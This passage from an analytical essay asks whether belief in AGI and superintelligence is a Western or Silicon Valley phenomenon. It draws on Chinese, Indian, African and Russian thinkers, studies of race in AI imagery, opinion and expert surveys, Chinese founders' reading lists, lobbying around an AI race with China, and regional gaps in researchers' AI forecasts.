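China is a better test of the Christian explanation. Kang Youwei, a Confucian scholar who fled the country after a failed attempt at reform in 1898, wrote most of the *Book of Great Unity* in India in 1901 and 1902. He blamed human suffering on boundaries between nations, classes, races, sexes and families, and proposed abolishing them all. A world government would own land and factories, public nurseries would raise the children, and machines would take over much of the work. No longer needing to toil, people would study the Daoist arts of long life, then Buddhism, and in the end "roaming the heavens".

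Immortality and the cosmos are both present in Kang's vision, and their sources are Daoist and Buddhist. Kang also saw history as progressing from an age of disorder through an age of approaching peace to the Great Unity, a scheme he took from Confucian commentary. He even proposed a eugenic programme, hoping that migration, diet and intermarriage would make dark skin disappear. A vision of this kind evidently doesn't need a Christian inheritance. But Kang knew the Chinese version of Edward Bellamy's American utopia *Looking Backward*, which missionaries had published in the 1890s.

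Kang's pupil Liang Qichao imagined a different future in his unfinished 1902 novel, *The Future of New China*, which openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* retells. In 2062, the Queen of England and the Emperor of Japan travel to Nanjing for the fiftieth anniversary of a Chinese republic. A descendant of Confucius lectures on how the country became rich and democratic, and the foreigners in the crowd all understand Chinese. Liang wrote the novel in exile, to persuade a humiliated people that science and technology could make China the place where the future happened. Nobody in it becomes immortal or builds a mind, but here too technology gives history a direction, toward saving the nation.

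openDemocracy sees Liang's hopes continuing in Chinese science fiction today, and contrasts them with an English fascination with machine consciousness that began with *Frankenstein* in 1818. The contrast is a bit too neat. *Liezi*, a Daoist classic, has a story about a craftsman who presents a king with an artificial man that sings and dances. It winks at the king's concubines, and the king is so angry that the craftsman has to take it apart to prove it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer. The king then wonders whether human skill can equal nature's. That is a story about a convincing artificial person, and it owes nothing to England. What it lacks is any suggestion that the artificial man might improve itself or that history would be different afterwards.

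### Geraci in Bangalore

Geraci, who had found an apocalyptic pattern in American books on AI, went to India to see what became of the idea there. He spent five months of 2012–13 at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore and interviewed nearly 100 scientists and engineers from universities, companies and hacker groups, as he recounts in an essay for ISSR, a society for the study of science and religion. He returned in 2018–19, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Robert M Geraci, PhD*. His book *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compares India and the United States.

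Geraci's *A tale of two futures* compares Christian and Hindu views of history. In the Christian view, history moves in a line and ends once, with the New Jerusalem. American enthusiasts for the singularity kept this linear view but changed the ending. In Hindu tradition, the world declines through successive ages from the glorious *satya yuga* to the present *kali yuga*, a time of misery, and then the glorious age returns. Geraci argues that technology can bring about the new world in either story. In the Hindu story, however, the new golden age will decline as the last one did. By the traditional reckoning, the *kali yuga* will also last about another 427,000 years, so anyone who expects AI to end it soon departs from the tradition.

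Some people in India apparently share the Californian idea of a machine that ends one era and begins another, and they identify it with a god. In *Book Reviews of Prof. Geraci's Futures of Artificial Intelligence* (Kuppa and Patel), the computer scientist Suril Patel repeats a saying that Geraci had come across, "Kalki is AI". Kalki, the tenth incarnation of the god Vishnu, is expected to restore moral order and restart the cycle of ages. Patel links the saying to holy men in the north and a café owner in the south, but a few conversations can't show how many Indians think this way.

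The scientists Geraci interviewed were less enthusiastic, and most rejected the idea that people might upload their minds and live forever, although younger Indians were asking about it. Hinduism offers a reason to find the idea unappealing, because its aim is *moksha*, release from the cycle of rebirth, and an uploaded mind that never dies would never be released. Patel doubts this matters much in practice. Hindu stories are full of people seeking a nectar of immortality, and an engineer who loves science fiction may not be guided by doctrine.

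Geraci often found views closer to Liang Qichao's. Scientists spoke of their work as a quasi-religious service to the nation, a habit that goes back to the struggle against British rule. Some Indians believe their ancestors already had advanced technology, an idea nationalists once used to counter British claims of superiority. Many, perhaps most, scientific establishments celebrate a yearly festival whose name roughly means "worship of the machines".

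According to the publisher's summary at Blackwell's, transhumanist ideas arrived in India and Indian scientists and futurists revised them in the light of Hindu values, so India isn't a case of independent invention. This bears on the content claim, since people who adopt an idea and then rework it are treating parts of it as foreign. It is weak evidence about prevalence, because Geraci's account gives no comparable figure for American scientists, most of whom would probably also have rejected mind uploading in 2012.

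### *Imagining AI* and *The Whiteness of AI*

Cave and Dihal's *Imagining AI* (2023) is the widest survey of such visions, with 25 chapters arranged by region. It came out of Global AI Narratives, a research project that ran from 2018 to 2022. The project's funders included the ethics unit of Google DeepMind, which is itself trying to build AGI, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. *Imagining AI* argues that Hollywood dominates how English speakers and many others picture AI, that a mostly white, male, American elite shapes much of the technology, and that other cultures had been imagining intelligent machines long before anyone could build one.

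One of its chapters, by Bogna Konior, discusses *Summa Technologiae*, which the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem published in 1964, a year before Good's paper. The book suggests that superintelligence is not just a Californian idea. Lem asked whether engineers could amplify intelligence as they had amplified muscle, and whether people could still govern themselves if they depended on machine advice they couldn't understand. Lem worked in Kraków, behind the Iron Curtain, but had read the same cybernetics as Good. The phrase "intelligence amplifier" came from Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who belonged to the same London discussion club as Good. The robot revolt that wipes out humanity is also older than Silicon Valley. It comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek.

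These examples count heavily against California as the origin, and hardly at all against Europe and its offshoots.

Cave and Dihal (2020) argue in *The Whiteness of AI* that English-speaking Westerners picture intelligent machines as ethnically White. They point to robots with European features, assistants that speak middle-class English, stock photographs, and films from *Metropolis* to *Ex Machina*. They also cite an experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tinted pictures of one robot to match different skin tones. Between 53% and 70% of participants assigned the robot the matching race, and only 7% to 20% chose "does not apply".

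Cave and Dihal argue that Westerners picture AI as White because they have long credited White people with the qualities they expect of it: intelligence, professional skill and power. They think it is not enough to say that White designers unknowingly make machines in their own image, because the same industry made Ming the Merciless, the alien villain of *Flash Gordon*, East Asian. Colonial thinkers treated the European mind as universal and other minds as limited by body and place, so Cave and Dihal hold that people who inherited this habit imagine a White machine when they imagine an artificial general intelligence. They add a darker reading, in which robot servants would let White people live in comfort without meeting people of other races.

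Some of Cave and Dihal's evidence is thin. Their first of two image searches found only four pictures in which race could be read, two of human hands and two of robots. White plastic is also common in appliances such as refrigerators, so a robot's colour may not signify race. The paper covers only the English-speaking West, so it doesn't show whether a Chinese illustrator would draw the robot differently. *Ex Machina* also has an East Asian android, although she is a silent servant. Her role fits Cave and Dihal's later reply to *More than Skin Deep* (Park, 2021), which had asked for more attention to gender and to the many forms whiteness takes. They argue in *Race and AI* that portrayals can vary without being diverse, because White machines get a broad range of roles and the rest get stereotypes.

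If they are right about the pictures, the popular image of AGI is local. That would not make the forecast local, since a language model has no face and Good's argument depends only on whether a machine can design a better machine. Ali, in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, also connects talk of existential risk with White people's fear of losing their dominance. This is hard to reconcile with 余's column, in which a Chinese financial writer with no such dominance to defend takes up the same fear of extinction.

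### Decolonial and Ubuntu arguments

African and decolonial writers mostly ask who makes the predictions about AI and who suffers the consequences, rather than offering rival predictions. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) builds on the concept of coloniality, the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, so this criticism comes partly from inside the AI industry.

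They find these patterns in five places: automated decisions about policing and welfare, the badly paid labelling of training data, the testing of unfinished systems on people with weak legal protection, the writing of international rules, and development projects. Their example of testing is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, which they say tried out its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them in Britain and America. The Kenyan election doesn't fit this account, since it came after the Brexit referendum and Trump's first victory. Their example of rule-making is stronger. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit because it didn't reflect their priorities.

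Mohamed and colleagues mention AGI when they discuss the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines from 2017 that concentrated on autonomous weapons and AGI safety. They call both "critical issues" but object that the principles did not address whose values they expressed or who would be hurt first, which in the case of weapons means people in the conflict zones of poor countries. These objections are compatible with expecting AGI by 2030.

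Mohamed and colleagues distinguish several versions of decolonial thinking, which have different implications for AGI. One rejects imitation of the West and puts local problems at the centre, which would make AGI somebody else's goal. Another keeps existing science and adds other ways of knowing, so research on AGI could continue with a broader idea of intelligence. A third examines science from the margins, including whose interests it serves. Abeba Birhane's chapter in *Imagining AI*, "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa", is closest to the first. Birhane argues that Western firms which sell ready-made AI as a cure for African problems crowd out local products and leave the continent dependent on foreign software. That dependence would be far greater if AGI arrived as a service from two or three American companies, so Birhane's argument is stronger the more likely one thinks that outcome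 is.

Ubuntu is a southern African concept of personhood, expressed in the Zulu saying that a person is a person through other people. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that in much African thought, people aren't born persons in the full sense but become persons by taking on obligations in a community, and can fail to do so. In 2020, the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi applied Ubuntu to AI and argued that the field had inherited the Western view that being rational is what makes someone a person.

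On this view, a machine that outperformed everyone at every task would not thereby become a person, and a contest over which mind is the most intelligent would miss what matters about minds. But the view doesn't clearly exclude machines, because if relationships make persons, a machine that kept its obligations might have a better claim to personhood than a brilliant one that had none. *Non-Human Agency in Igbo Cultural History* (Akpan, 2025) describes a Nigerian tradition that doesn't fully separate people from animals and spirits, and so might find room for machines more easily. These ideas don't affect OpenAI's definition of AGI, which mentions only economically valuable work. Ubuntu challenges the idea that such a system would be humanity's successor, and leaves open whether engineers can build it.

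The philosophers' views do not represent all of Africa. Hassan (2022), in *The Globalization of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that African visions of AI have become tied to stories of economic growth, progress and modernity. These visions sound more like Liang's novel than like Menkiti's philosophy. One critic of the way companies build AI, quoted in The Republic's *'Who Do We Imagine AI Is Built By and Built For?'*, says "We're not anti-AI" and asks Africans to draw on their own intellectual traditions when they decide what to build.

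### Which parts arose elsewhere

| Vision | Immortality | Expansion into space | Machines that surpass people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedorov | For everyone who ever lived | To house the resurrected | Absent |
| Tsiolkovsky | Only for atoms, which he thought could feel | The main aim | Absent |
| Kang | Through Daoist practice | As "roaming the heavens" | Absent |
| Liang | Absent | Absent | Absent |
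| "Kalki is AI" | Absent | Absent | A machine as divine agent |
| Lem | Discussed, with doubts | Discussed | Central |
| Ubuntu accounts | Ancestors stay in the community without technology | Absent | Possible, but not what makes a person |

The differences in the last column seem to reflect when each person wrote more than their culture. Fedorov and Kang, who hoped people would live forever but didn't imagine building machines smarter than people, wrote before there were computers. Lem and Good, who did imagine such machines, wrote after. Someone who has never seen a machine calculate has little reason to expect one to outthink everybody, so Fedorov and Kang's silence fits the hypothesis that people start to believe in such machines as machines become more capable.

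The idea that machines could evolve past their owners is an awkward exception, because it has the best claim of any part of this outlook to a Western origin. In *Erewhon* (1872), the English novelist Samuel Butler imagined a country that had destroyed its machines for fear that this would happen. Butler had only Darwin and the steam engine to go on, so Fedorov and Kang could have had the same idea, but they either didn't think of it or didn't care for it. Still, one English novelist is weak evidence for a theory of culture.

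### Do scholars find the differences they look for?

A book that asks experts on 20 or so places how each imagines AI will probably report that each imagines it differently, because contributors have little reason to write that their region thinks much like everyone else. Arranging the chapters by country also hides disagreement within countries. In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal acknowledge the latitude their method allows, quoting a scholar who calls the evidence in such work "more interpretive than tangible". A stricter test would remove the names and places from stories about AI and ask readers to guess where each came from.

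Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objects more bluntly that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic, not oppression. This does not answer Cave and Dihal, who write about how people picture AI, not how it works. It is a better answer to anyone who concludes from those pictures that AGI itself is a White fantasy.

The opposite bias is just as common here. Genovese sees Fedorov's ideas in Silicon Valley without tracing how they got there. In the 1970s, later writers applied the label "Russian cosmism" to a scattered group of thinkers. When Geraci asked Indian scientists for interviews about religion and science, dozens told him the two had nothing to do with each other. Padma Kuppa, a Michigan legislator and engineer who reviewed his book with Patel, saw hardly any practising Hindus in its acknowledgements. She found its vocabulary of resurrection, perfection and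 immortality "difficult, awkward and oppressive for a Hindu", because it recalled the missionaries. Scholars who use Christian categories to study Bangalore may find apocalyptic beliefs there only because of those categories.

Mohamed and colleagues warn against reducing the world to "West and the rest". Geraci says one should hesitate to treat belief as monolithic even within a single culture, and he calls what he found in India "local versions of global trends". He reported that most of the scientists he met in Bangalore did not hope to upload their minds. This evidence deserves the most trust because Geraci had made his name studying people who do, and so had little reason to want this result.

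## Silicon Valley compared with other Americans and with its followers abroad

If enthusiasm about AGI were an American trait, Americans outside the AI industry would share it. In 2024, Pew Research Center asked the same questions of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States who had been authors or presenters at one of 21 AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) gives the main results, and Pew's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* adds the forecasts.

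| Answer | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
| AI will cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |

Nationality can't explain a 39-point gap between two groups in the same country. The public has not become more enthusiastic about AI since then. Slashdot mentions a newer Pew survey in which only 10% felt more excited than concerned.

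The experts are much keener on AI as a useful product but less likely to expect dramatic results. About 40% of the public thought AI would be able to think on its own within 20 years, while 48% of the experts called this unlikely. The questions were loosely worded (a chatbot might already seem to "think on its own", and "major harm" could mean fraud), so the answers don't show that ordinary Americans believe in superintelligence, but they do suggest that AI expertise and technophilosophical enthusiasm are different things.

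"AI experts" is also a broad category. The conferences Pew used to find them covered business, policy and ethics as well as engineering, and the results describe only the experts who replied. Among those, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. The difference between experts at companies (63%) and at universities (55%) was much smaller.

### Forecasters, heavy users and a Harvard audience

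Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey, from April and May 2026, on AI's likely impact by 2040. The respondents were AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). They rated the impact on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10.

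| Group | Mean rating, summer 2025 | Mean rating, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters changed their views the most. Since they generally don't build AI for a living, this is good evidence that people's beliefs about AI follow its capabilities. They aren't fully independent, though, because forecasting is a popular hobby among rationalists. The public's views barely changed, so the gap between the public and experts widened.

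Even most of the experts didn't expect AGI soon. The institute defined it as a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all economically useful desk work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. These dates may be too late. The experts expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, and Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still running. Still, the people convinced that AGI is a few years away are evidently a smaller group than the AI profession.

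Even if people agreed about when highly capable AI would arrive, they would still disagree about its effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from economists, AI specialists, accurate forecasters and the public. The experts disagreed mainly about what such AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly it would arrive.

Anthropic (2026), a company that builds such systems, commissioned the largest of these surveys. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents chose their three main hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases came first, with 48%, while 23% chose technological progress. They also marked which of 20 possible harms worried them. Job loss worried 64%, becoming unable to think for oneself 56%, and misinformation 52%. Each of the other harms worried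 at least a quarter of respondents but not a majority, so between a quarter and a half feared AI "going rogue". More respondents worried about criminals, surveillance and terrorism than about AI going rogue.

Anthropic found little difference between states, parties or levels of education on most questions. This suggests that even California is too broad a group to stand in for Silicon Valley, since most Californians don't work in AI.

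About 6% of the respondents used AI every day both at work and at home. They worried less than other Americans about every harm on the list, and fewer of them wanted to slow AI down. If using AI were enough to produce the fearful version of the San Francisco outlook, one would expect them to worry more. However, early adopters of technology tend to be optimists anyway, and people can worry less about AI and still expect AGI. Only 15% of all respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI develops, fewer than trusted the federal government.

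A question about extinction gets a different response. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare several audiences' answers to the same sentence:

| Audience | Date | Number | Agreed |
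|---|---|---|---|
| American voters | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | about 40% |
| People at a Harvard book talk, before it began | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |
| The same people afterwards | March 2026 | 89 | 96% |

The talk was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. People who attend a talk about a book with that title are not a representative sample, so the 93% is no surprise. The more interesting result is that Harvard undergraduates agreed much less than the average voter, which suggests that concern about extinction is not a fashion among the highly educated.

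The 70% may overstate how worried voters are, though. A voter can agree that preventing extinction should be a priority without thinking it at all likely, and agreeing with a pollster commits them to nothing. Anthropic's respondents, who saw a rogue AI listed alongside 19 other harms, were more concerned about their jobs.

Kestin and Soares also show how quickly the argument can persuade receptive newcomers. After an event of about an hour that included counterarguments, nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. These numbers are tiny, and people who have just listened to a speaker may want to agree with him, but the newcomers could follow the case without having spent years in Berkeley.

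### Where the believers live and where they came from

The communities that did most to spread concern about superintelligence are less concentrated in California than their reputation suggests. *EA Survey 2024*, by Elsey and Moss, found that 34.4% of the effective altruists surveyed lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain, 32% elsewhere in Europe and 20% in the rest of the world. More lived in London (6.7%) than in the San Francisco Bay Area (5.7%). Respondents in Britain also gave AI risk a somewhat higher priority than those in the United States.

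They are still overwhelmingly from rich countries. Low- and middle-income countries supplied about 7% of respondents, and about half of those lived in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines, which together have some three billion people. Estonia, with little more than one million, supplied 1.9%. (Elsey and Moss warn that an energetic local organiser can inflate a small country's figure.)

The rationalists are more concentrated in English-speaking countries. About half of the respondents to one LessWrong census lived in the United States. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), from the widely read rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten, covers 5,975 responses. A commenter on the blog calculated that almost 75% came from the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. Since both communities write mostly in English, language may explain as much of this concentration as culture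 does.

These surveys cover readers and sympathisers. Many of the people who build the systems in the United States come from China or India. MacroPolo, an American research group that studied China, traced the backgrounds of researchers who had leading papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The 11 recruits Meta listed when it announced its superintelligence laboratory in 2025 were all immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to the New York Times. Others in the industry grew up in India, including the heads of Google and Microsoft.

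"Western" therefore describes the employers better than the staff. If growing up in China made people unable to take superintelligence seriously, American laboratories would have trouble recruiting Chinese researchers to work on it. But birthplace figures don't show what the recruits believe or when they came to believe it. A researcher from Hefei might have arrived in California already expecting AGI, adopted the idea from colleagues, or joined for the salary and the computers. People who emigrate to work on AI are also unusual, so their views are poor evidence of what most people in China or India think.

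This evidence is consistent with the claim that the outlook began in Britain and America, because immigrants can join a tradition that started there. But most Americans don't hold the outlook, and many people born in Asia work at its centre, so it is more accurate to call it common in a professional community with its main offices in California than in the United States or the West.

### What engineers and founders in China read

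A community of this kind can have members who live elsewhere. The writer Afra Wang describes one in *Topology of "China AI"*, a 2025 interview with an engineer called H, who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. H studied in California. He starts the day by scrolling through X and treats *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book about minds and self-reference, as scripture. After ChatGPT came out, he deleted Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, because he found only recycled opinions there. He debates on LessWrong, where he has argued about what the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is and met a Russian exile living in Argentina.

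H is the kind of person one would expect to find if the outlook spread through texts and training. Yet he thinks it has spread very little around him. He complains that Chinese AI suffers from "metaphysical poverty", with everyone too busy building to ask what the technology is, and that Silicon Valley has the opposite problem. Asked who in the Chinese industry truly believes in AGI, he could name perhaps one founder, DeepSeek's. However, Wang first told H that few people in China believe in AGI and then asked whether he agreed, so H's answer, "Completely", is weaker evidence. Wang also edited the conversation heavily. And H, an engineer who spends his evenings on LessWrong, has a high standard for philosophical seriousness, so his colleagues may believe in AGI more than he thinks.

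The books Chinese founders read help explain how someone could absorb much of Silicon Valley's thinking without its ideas about superintelligence. Wang's *The China Tech Canon* begins with Lei Jun, who founded the phone maker Xiaomi. As a student in 1987, he lost several nights' sleep to a crude translation of *Fire in the Valley*, a history of the personal computer. Wang Xing of the delivery company Meituan recommends Thiel's *Zero to One*. Zhang Xiaolong, who created the app WeChat, told product managers that their knowledge was incomplete until they had read *Out of Control* by Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired*. Yang Zhilin, who runs the AI company Moonshot, credits *The Beginning of Infinity* by the physicist David Deutsch.

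Most of these are books about building companies. Kelly's and Deutsch's have a larger scope, and Kelly's picture of technology as an autonomous force is close to the determinism that Barbrook and Cameron disliked in *Wired*. But Wang's account doesn't mention Bostrom, Kurzweil or Yudkowsky. Chinese founders seem to have been most eager to adopt California's advice on getting rich and its faith in founders. Wang was writing about the technology industry as a whole, so a list made by AI researchers might look different.

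Chinese founders also read books that few Californians do. Some use Mao's selected works as a manual for organising a sales force, and win customers in small cities before large ones, as Mao's armies surrounded cities from the countryside. Alibaba took the names of its meeting rooms from Jin Yong's martial-arts novels. Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* is a source of business slang, including "technological explosion", a term for a civilisation's sudden leap ahead of its rivals, which founders can use without having heard of Good.

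China has a home-grown technological creed too. Sinica Podcast's *Afra Wang on "The Morning Star of Lingao"* discusses the "Industrial Party", a loose current of opinion whose founding text is a collaboratively written novel about time travellers who start an industrial revolution in Ming-dynasty Hainan. Wang describes its followers as people who think manufacturing and self-sufficiency can solve almost any problem. They are as sure as Silicon Valley's enthusiasts that technology gives history a direction, but they are thinking of steel and machine tools.

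Wang argues more broadly that ideas have mostly flowed from the United States to China. Chinese investors listen to American podcasts and study American companies' accounts, while few Americans do the same for China. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) notes Alibaba's new interest in superintelligence, which may therefore come partly from American ideas.

### Masayoshi Son and the Gulf states

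Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is probably the most extravagant believer in artificial general intelligence outside the West. In 2017 he told an industry conference in Barcelona that the singularity would come within 30 years. In June 2024 he told shareholders that AI would be 10,000 times cleverer than people within about a decade, and that he had been born to make this happen. In January 2025 SoftBank joined OpenAI and others in announcing Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres in the United States.

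Son's case is good evidence that a person needn't be Western to hold the outlook in full, including the sense of personal destiny. But it gives little reason to think that anyone outside the West arrived at the outlook independently, because Son finished school in California, took a degree at Berkeley, and learned about computers near where the outlook was forming. The views of one billionaire also don't show what Japanese people in general think.

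The Gulf states are harder to classify, because their governments have bet very heavily on AI products and industry but it is unclear whether their leaders expect superintelligence. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund promised $45 billion to Son's first Vision Fund. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and an Abu Dhabi fund, MGX, became one of Stargate's first investors. Their rulers clearly expect AI to matter a great deal, but countries with cheap energy and a need for income after oil would have good reason to build data centres even if AI were just another profitable industry. Saudi Arabia also declared a robot called Sophia a citizen in 2017. The robot's maker employed Ben Goertzel, of the old Extropian circle, as chief scientist, but the announcement came at an investment conference and was mostly publicity.

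### Does the talk of AGI serve fundraising and lobbying?

Son has a commercial reason to talk up AI because he sells shares in SoftBank. Perhaps the outlook is concentrated in San Francisco because it pays best there. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the best-documented case for this explanation, though its publisher's main funder also paid for some of the organisations it describes.

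In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that rules on technologies such as face recognition would let Chinese firms get ahead. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and linked every request to it, including one for looser copyright rules.

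Companies also used the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on selling chips to China, because China might otherwise build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, said America would win by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits that company's business, which is some reason to think commercial interests influence the argument.

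This is strong evidence about the race story but much weaker evidence about belief in AGI, because people can tell the race story without believing in AGI. Zuckerberg's 2018 warning didn't depend on that belief. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI who came from Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", while the administration he served was still seeking "global dominance" in AI. Altman's claim about a Chinese project may have been unfounded, but he could have exaggerated about China and still been sincere about AGI.

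Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky came earlier and had no product to sell, which is also evidence against a purely commercial explanation. H gains nothing obvious from arguing on LessWrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner does have a financial reason to keep promoting his forecast. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, he started a hedge fund of the same name, which now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests in chips, energy and data centres. But someone who sincerely believed the forecast would also invest on it.

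Money more plausibly explains which believers get heard. Investors give more to founders who promise more, and officials listen longer to warnings that mention China, so sincere believers whose views are useful to investors or officials gain more influence than those whose views are inconvenient. This would help explain why the outlook is more prominent in America. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, whereas the Chinese company Zhipu raised about $2 billion in total from its private rounds and stock-market flotation, according to Transformer. Founders in Beijing have had less to gain from promising superintelligence, whatever they privately expect.

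The idea of an AI race affects other countries even where nobody believes it. In the summer of 2025, while an international AI conference was under way in Shanghai, the White House published its AI plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant complained that the opening line had made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

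## What AI researchers from different regions expect

In surveys of AI researchers, those with Asian backgrounds expect human-level AI sooner than Westerners do. We would expect the opposite if enthusiasm about AGI were more common in the West. The surveys have asked researchers who publish at the same conferences the same questions several times since 2016. The engineer H's impression that hardly anyone in Chinese AI believed in AGI is hard to check, but these surveys allow a fair comparison by region because the respondents do similar work.

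The main surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". This is stricter than most definitions of AGI, because a machine that can do all office work but not plumbing doesn't qualify.

### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in May and June 2016. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Each person gave several dates or probabilities for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace's team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The chance of HLMI reached 50% after 45 years for the whole group, 30 years for Asian respondents and 74 years for North Americans. The gap was slightly wider between the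 two countries with the most respondents, with a median of 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

Grace's team classed respondents as "Asian" if they took their undergraduate degree in Asia, using this as a stand-in for country of origin. A Peking University graduate who worked at Google in California would count as Asian, and many of the Asian respondents had since moved abroad. The figures therefore can't show whether researchers working in China expected HLMI sooner than researchers working in America.

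Perhaps the Asian respondents were just younger, or less distinguished. To check, the team ran a regression that predicted the logarithm of each person's forecast from their region, gender, citations and seniority, and from the wording of the question. Roughly,

log(years until HLMI) = constant + region term + other terms

where the region term is zero for Asia, 1.05 for North America and 0.52 for Europe. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the original number, so these terms convert to

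*e*^1.05 ≈ 2.9 and *e*^0.52 ≈ 1.7

North Americans thus forecast a wait about 2.9 times as long as otherwise similar Asians did, and Europeans one about 1.7 times as long. The sample was small, and the standard error of 0.21 on the North American term gives a range of about 1.9 to 4.3 times. Seniority and citations made no detectable difference. In proportional terms, Europeans were as far from North Americans as from Asians, which makes it hard to treat the West as one group.

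The team also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do particular jobs. These are the median numbers of years for a 50% chance:

| Job | Asia | Europe | North America | North America minus Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 9.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.2 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 14.6 |
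| All occupations | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 64.4 |

Asian and North American respondents gave almost the same forecast for truck drivers. Companies were already testing self-driving vehicles in 2016, so perhaps people disagree less when they can judge existing machines than when they have to imagine future ones. But distance in time can't fully explain the disagreement, because North Americans' forecast for salespeople was twice as long as Asians', even though both groups expected AI to be able to do that job fairly soon. The truck-driver figures are also evidence against the idea that Asian respondents give shorter forecasts whatever the question.

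Europeans expected machines to replace AI researchers sooner than respondents from other regions did, and this is the job that matters most for an intelligence explosion. So the regional ranking on HLMI doesn't apply to every belief in the Silicon Valley outlook.

The 44-year gap between the Asian and North American forecasts should probably not be read as precise, because a change in the question's wording made a larger difference. Asian respondents who were asked about all tasks gave 30 years, while those who were asked about all occupations gave 104, a difference of 74 years. The two forecasts should be close, since machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job.

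### Did the gap close?

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences, which produced 296 usable sets of forecasts. Its definition was a bit easier to meet, requiring machines to beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. People with Asian degrees again gave earlier dates than people with North American ones. The paper describes the Asian forecasts as 49% shorter, but this treats a logarithmic coefficient as a percentage. The correct figure is just under 40%, which makes the North American forecasts about 1.6 times as long.

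This is weak support for a regional gap. Zhang and colleagues tested many possible influences on people's forecasts, and if you test enough of them, some will look significant by chance. They report that none of their results, including this one, would remain significant after a standard correction for this problem (Holm's). They also note that inferring someone's origin from where they took their first degree can be wrong in up to 20% of cases.

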